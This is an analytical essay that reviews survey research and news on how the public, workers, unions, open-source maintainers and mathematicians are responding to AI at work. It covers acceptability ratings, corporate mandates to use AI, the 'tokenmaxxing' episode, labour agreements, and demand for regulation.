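In their second question, Friis and Riley asked participants to assume that AI was better. In real life, people have to be convinced, and a company has an interest in claiming that its AI outperforms nurses. Participants also answered the two versions one after the other, so some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to.

Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, even though the technology has improved greatly, and Swiss acceptance of it fell between 2022 and 2023. Neither survey asked about replacing people in particular occupations, so they don't refute Friis and Riley, but they are a reason to doubt that acceptance will rise automatically as AI improves.

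People who oppose AI on moral grounds seem especially hard to persuade. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies covering four applications of AI. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results, since support for automating an occupation can pass 50% while a committed minority stays opposed.

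Moral objections to AI also predict behaviour. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a summary of the same research by de Mello and colleagues. A rise of one standard deviation in a person's moralization score predicted a 42% drop in their actual use of AI, measured up to 573 days after the survey. The finding doesn't show that people who say they would accept a better AI will do so when it arrives.

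A direct test would be to repeat the first of Friis and Riley's questions every year. If AI's performance is the real obstacle, support for using it should rise fastest in the occupations where it has improved most.

### What makes a use of AI acceptable?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons. Each person saw 12. For each use they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. These are the results for all ten workplace uses:

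| Use of AI at work | Acceptability | Called it unnatural | Said it reduces accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting emails and summarising meetings | 5.88 | 8% | 34% |
| Creating work schedules | 5.70 | 15% | 37% |
| Taking on tedious roles such as data entry | 5.40 | 9% | 40% |
| Handling customer service without a human | 5.12 | 25% | 55% |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 | 30% | 32% |
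| Managing salary payments | 4.22 | 26% | 60% |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 40% | 44% |
| Evaluating performance and deciding promotions | 3.64 | 32% | 64% |
| Deciding pay and rewards | 3.58 | 37% | 66% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 51% | 68% |

People accepted AI doing office chores but objected to it judging people. They also distinguished between using AI and replacing someone with it. For example, using AI to detect financial fraud scored 5.60, among the most acceptable of the 100 uses, yet Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the occupations where people have moral objections to AI despite its capability.

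Eriksson and colleagues then tested how well the five qualities predict acceptability. They fitted a formula to 99 of the uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each use in turn. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6% when they used only risk and benefit. For uses by organisations, the formula is

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

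where each quality is the fraction of people who ticked it. For hiring without human review, the fractions are 0.64, 0.45, 0.27, 0.51 and 0.68, and the formula gives 2.72, almost exactly the actual 2.73.

The formula also suggests a limit to how much better performance could raise acceptability. If the share of people who thought AI hiring was risky fell from 64% to 10% and nothing else changed, its predicted acceptability would rise to about 3.6, still below neutral. Benefit was the strongest predictor for personal uses but had no statistically significant effect for uses by organisations. For "replacing a worker because AI is more efficient", the formula predicts 4.05, but people rated it 3.68. The gap may reflect harm to the worker, which none of the five qualities measures, though one case is weak evidence.

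The 91.4% probably overstates how much the qualities shape people's judgments, because the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who dislikes a use may attribute every bad quality to it. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable and people who didn't, the qualities explained 46.6%. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20), so pointing to benefits may not win over opponents.

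### Reasons for and against AI in five jobs

For *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 Americans and others recruited online to consider an AI that did each of five jobs.

 

Participants said whether someone should develop an AI system, whether they would use it, and why. The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats the act itself as right or wrong. They checked a sample of the model's classifications against human judgments.

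| AI doing the job of | Should be developed | Would use it | Rule-based reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% | 8% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% | 11% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% | 22% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% | 30% |

People reasoned most from rules about the jobs they least wanted AI to do. Telemarketing was the only job for which more people would allow AI than would use it, by a margin of 17.

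The two kinds of objection are also hard to tell apart in the answers. One participant objected that AI "would not have human sympathy", and another that people need human interaction to learn properly. Mun and colleagues give both as examples of rule-based reasoning. But the objection about learning is a prediction that a trial in schools could prove wrong. The objection about sympathy could mean that AI is bad at comforting people, which might change, or that comfort from a machine is worthless however it feels.

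Participants also completed a sentence about what would change their minds. For the five jobs, 45% of answers mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs, and 43% mentioned how well the system worked. One supporter of the AI teacher would oppose it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. That objection is to how the AI is used, not to its performance or to AI itself, and it could explain why Friis and Riley's better AI did not gain support in some occupations.

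### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

Workers, unlike the general public, are judging their own jobs and know which parts they would be glad to lose. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first talked through their work in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether losing it might threaten their job. Then they rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want AI to do the task for them if it could do all of it.

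The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. That share depends heavily on the cutoff, because 3 means "moderately" and workers would still quite like to hand over a task rated 2.9. Workers were mildly interested in automating most tasks. The average was 2 ("slightly") or lower for only 6.2% of tasks, and 4 ("a lot") or higher for only 7.1%. Each task had only about eight ratings, so many tasks near the cutoff could have fallen on either side.

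For 69% of ratings of 3 or more, workers gave the reason that automation would free time for high-value work. They cited repetitiveness for 47%, better quality for 47%, and stress for about 26%. Developers who prefer to delegate tests and documentation seem to think similarly. Workers' dignity may depend on whether employers would let them spend the freed time on better work, which these ratings don't measure.

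When workers described in early 2025 how they might use AI, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Among them, 45% doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their job, and 16% said AI lacked human qualities. Their complaints were therefore more often about how well AI worked than about whether it should be used at all, and AI has become much more reliable since.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI specialists which tasks AI could already do, and sorted the tasks into four zones:

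| | Workers want automation | Workers don't want automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do the task | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| AI can't yet do the task | Research opportunity | Low priority |

The specialists' ratings are now well out of date. If workers' wishes stayed the same, better AI would move tasks from the bottom row to the top, and both the "red light" and "green light" zones would grow. Employers would then be able to automate more of the tasks that workers want to keep.

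Most workers wanted to keep some role in the work. In 45% of occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between the worker and AI.

### Is AI taking the enjoyable tasks?

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers how meaningful or pointless their tasks felt. The survey included the statement "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances" and others about freedom, accomplishment, status, relationships and happiness. The workers rated 171 tasks they knew well. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks, and compared tasks that patents suggest AI could do or speed up with tasks it probably couldn't.

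Tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's basic layouts, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student whose academic and personal problems overlap, depended more on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. Pointlessness was not among the seven significant differences, so the study provides no evidence that AI is mainly suited to the busywork workers would like to lose.

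When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis using only human ratings, without the language model's, six of the seven differences remained, but the difference in creativity did not. The evidence that AI is suited to tasks people enjoy and control is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is suited to creative tasks. A worker who enjoys a task exposed to AI may keep doing it without AI.

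### What developers build and what workers want

Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how they would design AI for the same tasks, and compared their answers with the workers'. The two groups differed most on whether AI should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers intended. In the 16 sectors where this gap was significant, it averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale. Workers also preferred tolerant, practical and flexible systems, while developers leaned towards strict, imaginative and determined ones. Strict software could be a nuisance, for example, to a teacher who wants to accept late coursework without a heavy penalty. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the individual and is open to challenge.

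Most of these comparisons again rest on imitated ratings, though the gap on politeness was nearly the same in the human answers. The "developers" were mainly software, data and IT staff recruited from a survey site. They use AI every week, but many may never have designed an AI product, so their answers are only a rough guide to what AI companies intend.

Start-ups' choices are more direct evidence of a mismatch. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, to the tasks their products address. About 41% of the matches fell in the "red light" and low-priority zones, where workers have little desire for automation. The investments centred on software development and business analysis. A start-up's customer is usually the employer, who may want to automate a task because paying people to do it is expensive.

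*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI developers can even profit from making work less meaningful. Suppose a translator accepts $25 an hour because she enjoys the work, but would want $35 if she didn't. Once a machine can translate as well as she can, the work may feel pointless to her even if she keeps her job. She would then want $35 to do it willingly, so the developer can charge up to about that much for the machine. A machine for a dull task that always paid $30 would bring in less, although that task originally cost employers more than translation. The paper has no data on what developers have built, but its model shows how a machine could be profitable and still leave people worse off overall, because workers bear the loss of enjoyment.

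## How are workers and the public responding?

Most open resistance to AI at work is milder than headlines about sabotage suggest. Unions have mainly won rights to notice, consent and pay, but few guarantees that members will keep their jobs. Open-source volunteers and mathematicians have objected mostly to losing time, credit or understanding. About two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but there is little sign yet that fear of AI decides how they vote.

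### Rules that require AI use

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected all of them to use AI. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and the company added questions about AI use to its performance reviews. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools and had no good reason. Hartley and colleagues write that firms increasingly consider AI adoption in annual reviews, and that some workers fear they are training their replacements.

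Meta, which owns Facebook, went further than most companies in tying performance to AI use. Fortune (2026) reports that its personnel chief announced in 2025 that the company would expect staff to show results from using AI the following year. heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage* reports that a new review system gives bigger bonuses to the highest-rated staff, though a manager said the system measures effectiveness, not activity. The company tracked hundreds of measures, including each engineer's use of tokens, the short chunks of text that AI models process.

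Some engineers responded by running up their token counts on purpose, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". One employee built a leaderboard of the heaviest users and took it down in April 2026, two days after the press found out. Microsoft had a similar leaderboard. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the top 20 at Microsoft included vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings and rarely wrote code, and one engineer there admitted to inflating their use.

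In September 2026 Meta told engineers that it would not judge them by token counts or adoption dashboards. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called this a clarification and said Meta had always assessed people on their contributions, but that some employees disagreed. Both accounts could be honest, because if a company tracks a number and says it expects AI-driven results, people will assume the number counts even if no manager ever uses it.

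By then AI agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, according to 龙's Chinese report on the memo, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. With use that high, Meta had little to gain from counting it. The pressure may have helped raise use that far, but the tools also improved a great deal over the same months.

### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to push staff to use AI. A firm that waits for staff to adopt it voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't wait, and pressure can work, as it did at the firm that ordered its developers to double their output. Voluntary adoption can also stall for reasons unrelated to the tool's usefulness, such as fear of what colleagues will think. Requiring everyone to use AI addresses that fear because nobody stands out for using it.

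However, managers may overestimate how much their staff gain from AI. In research commissioned by the software company monday.com, 43% of British directors and senior managers said AI had shortened their working day (Business Quarter, *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments*, 2026). *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers did not agree. A support agent who finishes a call early gets another call, so the time saved doesn't shorten the day as it can for a director who finishes a report early.

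Half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees about them, according to Dobson (2026), in *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’*. An employee could therefore get a poor review for failing to meet a requirement they didn't know about.

### How many workers sabotage AI?

The claim that about three in ten employees sabotage their company's AI comes from two surveys by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The 2025 survey covered 1,600 American employees and executives. The 2026 survey covered 2,400 people in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. According to Fortune (2026), 31% of employees admitted to sabotage in the first survey and 29% in the second, where the figure for the youngest workers was 44%.

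The 2025 survey defined "sabotage" broadly. According to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, it included putting company information into unapproved AI tools, using software the employer had not approved, and failing to report security breaches. The definition therefore covers some rule-breaking that isn't resistance to AI, such as an accountant pasting a spreadsheet into ChatGPT because the company's own chatbot is worse.

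About one in ten had gone further by deliberately producing poor work, tampering with performance figures to make AI look bad, or refusing to use it. The Star's *Survey* (2025) also gives one in ten for tampering and poor output. This is a better estimate of active resistance than the headline figure, which is about three times as high. It could still be too low, because people may not admit to damaging their employer's work, and the 2026 survey covered only people who used AI at work, so it missed anyone who refused to use it entirely.

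Writer also announced in 2026 that 60% of companies planned to lay off employees who wouldn't adopt AI. That figure reflects executives' stated intentions, and 75% of executives in the same survey said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance. Writer stands to gain if executives believe that staff are undermining AI or that rivals are firing employees who won't use it, since those executives are more likely to pay for help.

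### What unions have won

Hollywood set the main precedent for labor agreements on AI. Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, and AI was a central issue in both disputes. Later agreements cover games, software and news.

| Agreement | Main terms on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Film and television writers, 2023 | Studios could not require a writer to use AI and had to say if material they handed over was AI-generated. AI text could not reduce a writer's pay or credit. |
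| Film and television actors, 2023 | Studios needed an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica, and had to pay for the days the actor would have worked. They had to notify the union and bargain before using a wholly synthetic performer in a human role. |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | Companies need consent for digital replicas and must disclose how they use them. Performers can suspend consent during a strike. |
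| Game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax studios, 2025 | Microsoft must give notice when AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. |
| Journalists at Politico, 2024 | Managers must give 60 days' notice of technology that would materially affect jobs. AI used in newsgathering needs human oversight. |

Employers may still need fewer people despite these clauses. The writers' agreement protected the pay and credit of writers hired by studios, but most of its AI terms did nothing for writers who weren't hired. The minimum sizes for writing teams that the union won in the same strike probably did more to protect jobs.

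Consent to copy a performer's voice can also leave out other workers it affects. In 2025 Epic Games put an AI version of Darth Vader's voice into its game *Fortnite*, with permission from the estate of the actor James Earl Jones. Actors who might otherwise have imitated Vader had no say in it. The actors' union filed a charge with the American labour board, saying the company had replaced work by human performers without notice or bargaining.

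The notice clause at Politico has held up best. The site published AI-written summaries of live events during the 2024 party conventions, and later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases. The ruling showed that such clauses can be enforced, but it came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, long enough for a newsroom to change how it works.

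About 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so few programmers or office workers have such terms. Most are protected only by the law, their employer's policy and their ability to leave.

### Open-source projects

Volunteers write and check much of the software that companies depend on. Because they work in public, anyone can send them code, and AI has made it much easier to do so.

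Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The next month NetBSD, another operating system, began to presume that such code was tainted and to require prior approval for it. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, started declining it in 2025. Contributors to QEMU must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could do so for the output of a model trained on other people's work.

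Other projects allow AI but hold the sender accountable. Fedora, also a version of Linux, adopted a policy in October 2025 that requires contributors to disclose significant AI use and take responsibility for the result. Microsoft employees asked much the same of their co-workers, and in both cases the reason was that reviewers have limited time.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 because of a flood of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. Fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and volunteers had to read them all. Stenberg objected to people sending in reports without checking them, not to AI itself. He had praised researchers who used it to find many genuine bugs in curl.

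A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell whether a short piece of code came from AI. It may also lead people to hide their AI use, as freelancers do when clients forbid it. A ban is still useful because it lets maintainers reject a suspicious contribution without spending an hour proving what is wrong with it.

### The mathematicians

Mathematicians are an unusual case because AI began to do the most admired part of their work while their jobs were mostly secure. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026, was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. In late July, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. One professor called it "a dick move," Coda Story reported.

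On September 11, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*), 25 Fields medallists issued their own declaration. By September 16 it had more than 7,200 signatures. That is a lot in five days, but we can't tell from signatures what share of mathematicians agree.

The Leiden group focused mainly on credit and the rules of the profession. It asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to trace and cite the human work behind AI results, and to keep credit and responsibility with people. It also warned that AI could distort hiring, funding and recognition, with students and early-career researchers suffering most. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind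 the competition results it announced in 2024.

The medallists were more concerned with understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) argues that solving a problem matters mainly as a sign that people have understood something new. A proof normally passes through talks, discussion and simplification until a student can learn it from a textbook. If companies announce proofs faster than people can absorb them, the number of known truths grows, but shared understanding may not. The medallists don't mention job losses.

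If every AI proof came with a perfect explanation and complete citations, most of the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements would disappear, and so would the Leiden group's complaint about attribution. But a mathematician who had spent ten years on a problem that AI solved would still have lost the chance to solve it first, and students would have one fewer problem to learn from.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first. His response in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) compares this with finding longitude at sea, once a celebrated problem that satellite navigation now solves for everyone. He also points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The comparison works for people who only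 use the results, but less well for those who must interpret AI proofs, because they need the training that comes from working on hard problems.

In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but also blames the profession. Universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, and he thinks it strange to do that and then blame machines for being good at producing results.

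Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter about it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. As with programmers, this difference affects how people cope, because someone who loves solving problems has more to lose than someone who would happily study a proof from any source. Gowers has lost something too, since his group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have managed it without that insight.

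The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI's benefits to economics to be enormous, but he finds it disturbing that people may stop carrying economic ideas in their heads. He also acknowledges that he could lose status, since much of his own rests on those ideas (Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*).

### Demand for regulation

In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. The "too little" group included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation.

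The survey is less informative about what respondents want the government to do. Someone worried about deepfakes and someone worried about layoffs could both answer "too little" but support different bills. About half (52%) thought the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead.

The people who avoid AI only partly overlap with those who want it regulated. In the February poll by Change Research, voters who avoided AI or didn't use it tended to be older and leaned Republican, while demand for regulation is strongest among Democrats.

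Opposition to AI is most concrete when it concerns local data centres. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% of all adults who were strongly opposed, and 21% were in favour. At a few graduation ceremonies in 2026, students booed speakers who praised AI. These incidents are weak evidence about students in general, but they fit the rise in concern among young adults.

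### Does fear of AI change votes?

In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. The figure was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Party also seems to affect how people feel about AI, and many people probably had a party before they had a view of AI, so the gap doesn't show that fear of AI makes people Democrats.

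The best evidence on voting is about industrial robots, not AI. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose characteristics made them more vulnerable to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right. These voters may have seen worse jobs around them and blamed immigration or trade, without thinking about robots.

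*No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) reports three studies in which Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen American workers about the effect of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. One possible reason is that people can accept that machines will take jobs and still distrust the government to spend money well.

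Both studies predate ChatGPT, and the people most exposed to generative AI are better educated, better paid and more likely to vote than the factory workers whom robots replaced. If AI does cost them jobs, their politics could change in ways that can't be predicted from the robot studies. So far neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump, "about the same" was a more common answer for AI regulation than for any other area, at 24%.
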